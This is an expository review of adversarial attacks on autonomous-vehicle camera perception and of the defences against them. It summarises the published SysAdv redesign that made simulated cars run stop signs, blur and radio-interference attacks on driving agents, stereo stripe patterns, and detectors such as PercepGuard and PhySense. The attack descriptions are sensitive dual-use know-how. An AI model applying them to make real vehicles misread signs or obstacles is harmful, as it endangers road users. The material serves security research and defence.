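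The attacks made the detectors miss the stop sign 5.2% to 71.2% of the time, with an average of about 45%. The researchers ran each combination ten times at 25, 30 and 35 mph. At every speed where the car stopped for a sign that wasn't attacked, it also stopped under every attack.

This is because the attacks worked less well near the sign. SIB hid the sign from the detector YOLOv3 in 53.1% of cases overall, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found it in 90.4% of frames. At that rate, the chance of the detector missing six given frames in a row is less than one in a million. The tracker was therefore always tracking the sign before the car reached its braking point.

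### What the redesigned attack changed

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks, in a method they call SysAdv, by changing the simulated views over which the computer optimises the pattern. Instead of weighting all image sizes equally, the new method gives a sign that is s pixels wide the weight

p(s) = (1/s²) / Σ(1/s_k²)

where the sum runs over all the sizes considered. A width of 30 pixels therefore counts four times as much as one of 60, as it does on a steady approach.

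The other change restricts the sizes to a critical range, from the distance where a detector can first find a clean sign to the distance where the car can no longer stop. In a separate simulation with RP2, a pattern optimised for sizes from 30 to 416 pixels hid the sign in 98.6% of frames at 4 to 5 metres, which was too close for hiding it to matter, but in none at 10 to 15 metres. A pattern optimised for 30 to 100 pixels hid it in only 6.7% of frames at 4 to 5 metres but in 68.3% at 10 to 15 metres.

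The researchers printed the new patterns, filmed them and repeated the simulated drives. Each pair of figures in the table gives the results before and after the redesign.

| Attack and detector | Sign missed, all distances | Sign missed, critical range | Stop signs run after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
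| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

On average, the car now ran the sign in about 70% of trials, compared with 20% when only the weights were changed and 28% when only the range was changed. The 10% result also required an extra step that smoothed the pattern.

The attack worked better on faster cars because they have to start braking farther from the sign. The redesigned FTE pattern hid the sign from YOLOv5 in at least 93% of frames beyond 20 metres, but in only 4% between 10 and 15 metres. A car at 35 mph needs about 20 metres to stop, so it had usually passed its braking point before YOLOv5 could reliably detect the sign.

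The redesigned attack still succeeded in every run with hard braking when the tracker kept objects for longer (40 frames, or 31 metres at 35 mph), presumably because the tracker never picked up the sign.

### Exceptions to the 0% result

The older attacks in the study may still be dangerous. When Wang and colleagues limited the car to gentle braking at 35 mph, it ran a stop sign bearing the original FTE pattern in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. The attack may not have caused all of these failures, because a gently braking car needs 36 metres to stop from that speed, and YOLOv5 detected even a clean sign in only about a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 metres. The paper gives no violation rate for a clean sign under these conditions.

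The researchers also tested a T-shirt pattern meant to hide the wearer from detectors. They added it to real videos digitally instead of printing it. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82% with the redesigned one. These figures also lack a comparison with ordinary clothes.

The simulation decides separately for each frame whether to remove a detection, which could bias the results in either direction. Real errors tend to come in groups, because the sign looks almost the same from one frame to the next. If a detector misses half of all frames at random, it has a 1.6% chance of missing all of six given frames. If it misses every frame in the first half of a band and none in the second, the tracker is almost certain to lose the sign. The simulation can therefore underestimate an attack with a moderate success rate. It can also overestimate a strong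 one, since a few detections in a row would be enough to start a track.

All the redesigned attacks required full knowledge of the detector. A car that remembers a sign until it has driven past would also be harder to fool than one that relies on a tracker like Apollo's.

### Two driving agents under attack

End-to-end systems offer fewer places to check for errors, because one network handles much of the processing from camera image to planned path. *AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, WACV 2026) tested two such systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. Both combine cameras with lidar, but the attacks changed only the camera images.

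The first attack blurred the images, as sound waves can do by disturbing an image stabiliser's motion sensors. The second added coloured bands like those caused by radio interference. The third made faint changes to the image data that lead detectors to report objects that aren't there. The attacker didn't know the agents' parameters and couldn't query them, and the experiment was entirely digital.

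The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation. Hitting a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, hitting a pedestrian by 0.5 and running a red light by 0.7. A car that finishes the route but hits two other vehicles therefore scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36. These are the scores for the blur and for the strongest interference:

| Attack | Frames affected | Transfuser | Interfuser |
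|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur | Every frame | 0.13 | 1.5 |
| Blur | Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| Blur | Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Coloured bands | Every frame | 0.26 | 60 |
| Coloured bands | Every 4th | 100 | 12.6 |
| Coloured bands | Every 11th | 21.6 | 100 |

The largest drops in score, of more than 99%, came from very different kinds of driving. Under constant blur, Transfuser covered 65% of the route, with 11 collisions and three red-light violations. With coloured bands in every frame, it got stuck after about three metres without committing any violation. Both runs scored close to zero, although only the one with blur would have been catastrophic on a real road.

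Both agents drove worse the more often blur occurred. The results for coloured bands look much more like chance. Transfuser drove perfectly when every fourth frame had strong bands but badly when only every eleventh did. Interfuser scored higher in three of its nine runs with bands than in its run without any attack, which it didn't finish in time because it kept stopping unnecessarily. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the position of the bands matters, and they acknowledge that the simulator has some randomness. They list only one result per setting, all from the same 1,130-metre route, so the effect of a weak attack can't be separated from chance.

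Interfuser has a safety controller that can override the network's plan, and Sahu and colleagues attribute the smaller losses to it. The controller did not help much against constant blur, when the car covered only 9% of the route and spent nearly half of that distance outside its lane.

### Half a second of stripes

The 2026 study *Illusion of Depth* is closer to a real road. The repeating patterns that Bhupathiraju and colleagues used against stereo cameras work because one stripe looks like the next, so the software can match the wrong stripes in the two pictures. Let B be the gap between the lenses, P the spacing of the stripes and Z the true distance. The possible matches then correspond to the distances

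Z′ = Z · B / (B + n · P)

where n is the number of stripes by which the match is wrong. With lenses 12 centimetres apart, stripes at the same spacing and n = 1, a surface 20 metres away seems to be 10 metres away. With stripes 6 centimetres apart and n = −1, it seems to be 40 metres away.

A repeated pattern gives the software several possible distances, but it can still pick the right one. *DepthVanish* (2025) describes a test in which a simple repeated patch 7 metres away appeared at 7.1 metres, so the researchers had to optimise the pattern further. By contrast, Bhupathiraju and colleagues report fine control over the apparent distance with simple patterns. They attribute the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated.

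The study's physical tests used a real vehicle and sensors at a controlled test facility. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and part of it appeared closer than it was. The emergency braking after half a second occurred in these physical tests, while the evidence for speeds of up to 40 km/h comes only from the CARLA simulator.

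Half a second is ten frames at 20 frames a second, well above the four that Apollo's tracker needs. If the driving framework in the test used Apollo's settings, the car would brake from the fourth frame until six frames after the pattern disappeared, or for about 0.6 seconds. Braking at 6 m/s² would slow it from 40 to 27 km/h in that time, and the main danger would be to the car behind.

Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that a striped fence can cause the same error without an attacker. The researchers also tested a model that combines stereo images with lidar, which is unusual in this field.

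### Links that remain untested

The largest gap in the research is testing on systems that combine sensors, known as sensor fusion. Zhang, Luo and colleagues surveyed 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, and researchers had tested only four of them on such systems. It is unknown whether the errors caused by the other 55 would remain after the system checked a second sensor.

The link from detection to prediction is also poorly tested. Researchers usually connect a detector, a tracker and a predictor of their choice, but Apollo switches between predictors depending on the situation. It reserves the neural network that researchers have attacked for close objects on roads without clear lane markings. On most roads, an attack on that network may therefore have no effect.

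Zhang, Luo and colleagues also identified 12 possible attacks that nobody had studied and tried three of them on recorded drives. In one, they changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and discarded the car's track and movement history. The new track was too short for the predictor to use, so the system briefly made no prediction for the car, even though the detector still detected it. In another, they delayed the lidar data by one second, and the combined detector missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead.

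The drives were recordings, so no car could react to these errors, and it is still unknown whether either would cause a collision. The survey's error graphs are hand-drawn and qualitative. They show which paths an error could take but not how likely each one is, and they leave out end-to-end systems.

### How each kind of test can mislead

Simulators can exaggerate the danger of an attack by making it too reliable. In *AD2*, the driving agents scored lowest when the blur affected every camera in every frame throughout the drive. Zhang, Luo and colleagues say that real attacks with sound or radio waves require precise alignment at close range. An attacker at the roadside could therefore hardly keep one up for a kilometre. The agents were also trained on simulated images, and networks trained that way may be unusually sensitive to distortions absent from their training data.

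Simulators can also hide problems. CARLA waited for each agent's response before advancing to the next time step, so a slow computer could not cause a late reaction. Researchers also choose whether to include a stop sign, a pedestrian or a car behind, and an unnecessary emergency stop looks harmless if the simulated road is empty.

A human driver is a poor substitute for the simulator. In PhysGAN's hand-steered test, the driver followed the network's errors only approximately, and at walking pace.

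Tests of a detector alone can overestimate an attack, as the five combinations from 2023 show. They can also rank attacks in the wrong order. The original RP2 stickers made YOLOv2 miss the sign 71.2% of the time but caused no violations. The redesigned FTE pattern made YOLOv5 miss it only 62.3% of the time, yet caused violations in every run at 35 mph. Some harmful errors would not even count as successful hiding attacks. When the car's label changed to "motorcycle", the detector still found an object in the right place, but the system lost track of the car.

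## What protects a camera, and what does the protection cost?

Many of the defences described so far work against one kind of attack. A lens hood blocks some ghosts, random row order breaks up laser stripes, training with shadows helps against shadow attacks, and GhostBusters recognises projected signs. An attacker can get around these by choosing another method, so a car also needs protection that doesn't depend on how someone altered the picture. Engineers can retrain the network, clean each picture before the network processes it, check whether the network's output makes sense, or compare that output with other sensors and a map.

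### Retraining the network and filtering the picture

In its full form, adversarial training solves

min over θ of E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where θ stands for the network's parameters, x for the picture, y for the correct answer, δ for the alteration and L for the network's error. The inner part looks for the most harmful alteration within the limit ε, and the outer part adjusts the network to reduce the error it causes. This makes training expensive, but the finished network runs as fast as before.

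Filters change the picture without changing the network. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and bit-depth reduction rounds the pixel values. Randomisation resizes the picture, pads it or adds noise. A diffusion model can also rebuild the picture, removing the attacker's alteration as if it were noise.

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared these defences on two networks. Supercombo, the network in openpilot, estimated the distance to the vehicle ahead in recorded drives. The researchers set up the other network, YOLOv8, to find only stop signs in photographs. All the attacks were digital, and they included random noise, FGSM, Auto-PGD and CAP-Attack. FGSM calculates an alteration from the network's parameters in one step, and Auto-PGD improves it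 over many steps. CAP-Attack adapts a patch on the vehicle ahead from frame to frame.

Random noise barely affected Supercombo, but Auto-PGD made vehicles within 20 metres seem 34 metres farther away on average. The table shows the average error compared with the estimate from the clean picture. A plus sign means the vehicle seemed too far away.

| Defence | Auto-PGD, 0–20 m | CAP-Attack, 0–20 m | Random noise, 60–80 m |
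|---|---|---|---|
| None | +34.5 m | +29.6 m | +0.1 m |
| Median filter | +25.6 m | +25.6 m | −1.9 m |
| Bit-depth reduction | +28.9 m | +28.2 m | −2.6 m |
| Randomisation | +5.0 m | +4.7 m | −24.2 m |
| Training on a mix of attacks | +5.8 m | +4.9 m | −43.0 m |
| Diffusion | +5.0 m | +8.4 m | −5.3 m |

The study doesn't report how these defences change the distance estimates for clean pictures. The last column is the closest substitute, because noise alone had almost no effect at that range.

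Randomisation seems to work well at close range, but its error there was already 4.5 metres with harmless noise. Under every attack, it made vehicles more than 60 metres away seem over 20 metres too close. Such errors would occur if the network could no longer detect the vehicle and output a middling distance instead. A car using this filter might brake for traffic that is still far away.

The error of −43.0 metres after adversarial training may be a mistake in the paper, because the retrained network was off by at most 1.5 metres at the same range under the three stronger attacks. But Chen and colleagues take the figure as evidence that adversarial training makes distant estimates worse.

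For stop signs, the choice of training examples mattered most. YOLOv8 found 61% of the signs altered with FGSM, and 95% after training on a mix of attacks. Training only on RP2, the method behind the 2018 stickers, left the figure for FGSM almost unchanged at 60%. It also lowered the share of signs found under random noise from 63% to 55%. The mixed training raised the share of RP2 signs found from 84% to 89%, while the median filter did not change it.

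Auto-PGD hardly affected stop-sign detection and did less damage than random noise. An optimised attack should do more damage than noise, so the researchers may have tuned it poorly for this task. The defences' good results against it are weak evidence that they work.

Chen and colleagues report results on unaltered pictures for only one defence, contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent different versions of the same picture similarly. A network trained this way found 97 to 98% of unaltered signs but at most 59% of signs altered with FGSM, slightly fewer than the original network found.

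The filters took about 20 milliseconds per picture. Diffusion took one to two seconds, during which a car at 30 mph covers 13 to 27 metres. Diffusion may also rebuild the picture incorrectly. In *PhySense*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested another diffusion method on vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians with adversarial patches. It changed the detector's output in 98% of the attacked pictures but produced the correct label in only about a quarter. Some of the rebuilt vehicles had extra wheels, probably because the diffusion model was trained on smaller pictures.

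### A person who moves like a car

Suppose a car follows another at 30 mph, 20 metres behind, and a pattern on the car ahead makes the detector label it "person". If a person were standing there, the gap would shrink by 13.4 metres in one second, to 6.6 metres, and by the pinhole formula the person would look three times as tall. But the box around the object stays the same size, because the pattern doesn't change how the car ahead moves. To fit both the label and the box, a person would have to run at 30 mph, which is faster than any sprinter.

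Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, built a detector called PercepGuard on this idea. For each frame, it uses only the position, height and width of the object's box. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and keeps a summary of what came before, uses these numbers to classify the object as a car, bus, truck, bike or pedestrian. If the result differs from the object detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm. Five frames are enough. The test videos had only five frames a second, so this covered about a second of movement. At 30 frames a second, it would cover 0.17 seconds.

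PercepGuard detected more than 99% of simulated attacks that caused cars to be classified as people, as long as the attacker didn't know about it. It raised false alarms for 5% of objects in recorded drives and 8% in a simulator. In tests on a campus, the researchers drove behind a vehicle that had a screen on its back or patterns projected onto it. PercepGuard also received the speed of the researchers' car in these tests, and it detected 43 of 45 attacks. It missed two when both vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a plausible speed for a pedestrian.

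A motion check can't tell a stop sign from a speed-limit sign, because both stand still. It also needs a bounding box from the detector, so it can't find an object that the detector has missed completely. It therefore offers little protection against most of the traffic-sign attacks. It can still expose some false signs, such as a stop sign on the back of a moving lorry, because real stop signs don't move.

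PhySense uses more evidence: an object's estimated size in three dimensions, its surface texture, its behaviour and its interactions with other road users, such as a car giving way to a cyclist. It then looks for the set of labels that best fits the whole scene, so it can suggest the correct label as well as raise an alarm. In tests on three driving datasets, it detected more than 99% of the wrong labels and corrected about 98%, in 37 milliseconds on average. Size was the most important clue, and without it PhySense corrected only 70%.

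Yu and colleagues also tried PhySense on 8.6 hours of driving with a Tesla Model 3, and the results were only slightly worse. They ran their own detector on recordings from the car's cameras, so the test does not show how Tesla's software would respond. Passing traffic sometimes blocked the view and caused errors.

A more recent method, described in *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026), estimates the probability of each label twice, once from appearance and once from motion. It measures the conflict between the two as

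E = D(P_motion ‖ P_appearance) + D(P_appearance ‖ P_motion)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also used in the study of cracked glass. If appearance suggests a person with 90% probability and a car with 10%, and motion suggests the reverse, E is 3.5. With 60% and 40% instead, it is only 0.16. When E exceeds a threshold, the system uses the label that fits the motion. On nuScenes, the method gave the correct label in 92.1% of cases, compared with 86.5% for an earlier method, and took 19 milliseconds instead of 42. PhySense's own study reports 98% on the same collection, so figures from different studies are a poor basis for ranking these methods.

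Other checks compare different parts of an object, different networks or different views:

- *VOGUES* (2024) reconstructs an object's parts and checks that they fit the label and move together consistently. It detected 96.78% of attacks with 3.29% false alarms.
- *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the boxes from an object detector with the output of a second network that marks each object's exact outline.
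- *AD²* uses pictures from three overlapping cameras at two successive moments and trains a network to recognise when they don't fit together.
- *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) gives a language model several frames at once. In one example, a stop sign is labelled correctly for three frames and becomes a speed-limit sign in the fourth, which real signs don't do.

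These checks work only if the attack is inconsistent in some way. A sticker that has the same effect in every frame would not cause the sudden change seen in the stop-sign example. *AdvSerial* (2026), which attacks pedestrian detectors mounted beside the road, tested both kinds of attack on a 3D detector that combines information over time. The detector filtered out attacks whose effect varied from frame to frame, but not the study's own pattern, which suppressed detections consistently.

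*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes an attack in which a fixed pattern on a vehicle imitates movement. The pattern looks different as the viewing angle changes, which makes the vehicle's 3D box drift steadily. The tracker and prediction software then treat the drift as real motion. A system that relied more on motion than appearance would therefore be using false information.

### An attacker who knows about the defence

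An attacker can buy a car, study its defences and design a pattern that fools them too. Testing a defence against older attacks therefore shows only how well it works against someone who doesn't know about it. In the harder test for PercepGuard, the attacker looked for the weakest pattern that would both make the object detector report "person" and change the bounding box so that PercepGuard accepted the label.

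With the largest patches, PercepGuard's detection rate fell from 100% to 86%. Adding the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object raised the rate to 99% in simulation, because changing the shape of a box doesn't make it plausible for a pedestrian to keep up with a car. If the attacker could also falsify the car's speed reading, the rate fell to 85%. PercepGuard detected only 42% of attacks in another simulation, where it didn't have the speed data and the attacker could alter more than half of the picture.

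The 2026 method based on appearance and motion gave the correct label in 72.4% of cases when attackers knew about it. Of the patterns made with one attack strategy, 12% got past PhySense at least once, as did 7% of those made with another, while a third strategy never worked. *VOGUES* reports that informed attackers needed alterations 30 times stronger than those in earlier work.

These results also depend on how thoroughly the researchers searched for attacks, so a low attack success rate may partly reflect a limited search. One of the strategies against PhySense was slow because it had to run every candidate pattern through the whole defence, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with more time could do better.

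Chen and colleagues appear to have prepared their attacks using the original networks and then reused them on the retrained ones. The improvements they report therefore don't show how well the retrained networks would resist attacks designed for them, such as the new scratches that He and colleagues used to fool a retrained network.

### What a 5% false-alarm rate means

If a car passes 300 objects in an hour of city driving and its defence raises a false alarm for 5% of them, there will be 15 false alarms an hour. If one object in a million is under attack and the defence catches every attack, that 5% rate would produce about 50,000 false alarms for each real attack. Even a rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 100.

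The rate can also vary between tests. PercepGuard's was 5% in its own study but 23.3% when Yu and colleagues tested it. PhySense's was about 5% on two driving datasets and 0% on the third.

A car can't brake at every alarm, but it could briefly keep a larger distance, rely more on another sensor or save the video for later review. Automatically replacing the label is riskier, because a person on an electric scooter or standing on a trailer moves like a vehicle. A system that relied more on motion than appearance might stop classifying them as a person.

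*Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) proposes a score for defences based on their speed, adaptability to new attacks, use of computing resources and how easy their decisions are to understand. The score does not include the false-alarm rate, which may decide whether a manufacturer can use a defence at all.

### Lidar, radar and maps

Radar measures distance with radio waves and can measure speed directly. Like lidar, it doesn't depend on the colours that a camera records. If someone projects a pedestrian onto the road or puts up a poster that a 3D detector detects as a car, the lidar still measures a flat surface. To deceive both the camera and the lidar, an attacker would have to make them report the same object in the same place at the same time. This is the main argument that sensor fusion stops camera-only attacks.

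How much fusion helps depends on what the car does when the sensors disagree. Suppose an attack fools the camera in 80% of attempts and the lidar makes the matching mistake by chance in 1%:

| Rule | Hiding attack succeeds | Creation attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | 0.8% | about 80% |
| Brake only if both sensors report it | about 80% | 0.8% |

A simple rule therefore protects well against one type of attack but not at all against the other. Real systems weigh the sensors' confidence in more complicated ways. In late fusion, each sensor's software finds objects separately, and the system then matches the detections. In early fusion, one network processes data from both sensors and learns how much to rely on each, so lidar data can't automatically override camera data.

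Fusion also cannot check some of the camera's information against another sensor, and many attacks target that information. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* points out that the camera is the only sensor that can read traffic signs, identify lane markings and see the colour of a traffic light. Lidar can confirm that a sign is there, but not whether its limit is 30 or 80.

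If a map shows a stop sign at a junction, the car can stop even when the camera misses the sign. But maps go out of date and often omit temporary signs at roadworks. A cautious car could obey the lower of the map's and the camera's speed limits, and stop if either source shows a stop sign. An attacker could then still slow or stop the car, but couldn't make it exceed the mapped speed limit or miss a mapped stop sign.

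*SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, April 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found only seven that attacked fused systems, which combine data from several sensors. In some of the seven, manipulating one sensor was enough to disrupt the combined result. In others, the attack deceived several sensors together, for example with an object whose shape and surface misled both camera and lidar. Sixteen of the 48 studies proposed fusion as a defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack they described.

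Khan, Islam and Hasan also added a picture of a pedestrian and matching lidar points to recorded data, and the detector reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74. This is weak evidence against fusion because the test was entirely digital and assumed that the attacker could already produce convincing data for both sensors at once. Elsewhere, the paper also describes the detector, PointPillars, as using only lidar, so it may never have processed the picture.

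Gupta and Passerone describe stronger evidence, an attack that researchers tested on five models covering three ways of combining camera and lidar. It adds false lidar data that agrees with the camera image. This can work because a camera gives an object's direction much more reliably than its distance. Because the attack targets lidar, it doesn't show that a sticker or projector aimed only at the camera would succeed.

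The two driving agents in *AD²* are more relevant because they had lidar and still drove disastrously in simulation when only the camera images were blurred. Sensor fusion should stop many simple phantoms, but researchers have tested too few camera attacks on fused systems to say how many other attacks it would stop.

### Cars that rely on cameras alone

There are reasonable arguments for Tesla's decision to rely on cameras alone. Cameras are cheap, and every car needs them to read signs and traffic lights anyway. An additional sensor gives attackers another target, and engineers have to decide which sensor the car should use when the readings conflict.

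A camera-only car can also run many of the checks described above. PhySense estimates size and motion from camera images, and cameras with overlapping views can check each other. A ghost from a projector depends on the individual lens, so it would probably appear in a different place in each camera or in only one. But a printed poster or a shadow is part of the scene, so every camera facing it would record it.

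The disadvantage of relying only on cameras is that the same condition can affect all of them at once. Low sun or airborne dust can impair several cameras, as in the crashes that led to NHTSA's investigation, and the car then has no other type of sensor to fall back on. Nobody has published a comparison of the same attacks on camera-only production cars and production cars that combine cameras with other sensors, so it is unknown how much this increases the risk from deliberate attacks.

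### What rules and standards require

UN Regulation 155, the main binding rule on vehicle cybersecurity, has applied to all new cars in the European Union since July 2024. Manufacturers must identify and reduce the security risks to each type of vehicle, test their measures and watch for new attacks. The regulation's list of threats is mostly about hacking, such as false messages and manipulated software updates. It includes manipulation of the information that a sensor collects, but the example given is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor, not an attack on a camera.

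ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard from 2021, describes how to do such a risk assessment. Engineers list what an attacker could damage and how, rate how feasible and harmful each attack would be, and decide what to do about it. The standard doesn't prescribe particular technical defences.

Two other documents deal with safety rather than security. ISO 21448 (2022) covers dangers that arise when nothing is broken but a system isn't good enough for the situation, such as a camera facing a low sun. It excludes cybersecurity threats, so it would cover a tree's shadow that makes a car misread a sign, but the same shadow cast on purpose would fall under Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on AI components, including how to choose training data and show that a network is safe enough for its task.

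None of the four prescribes a physical test in which someone attacks a car's camera with a pattern, projector or shadow. The manufacturer assesses whether such attacks are a serious risk, and an approval authority reviews that assessment under Regulation 155. The United States doesn't apply the regulation. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary. Neither system gives buyers a score for how well a car's camera resists attack.
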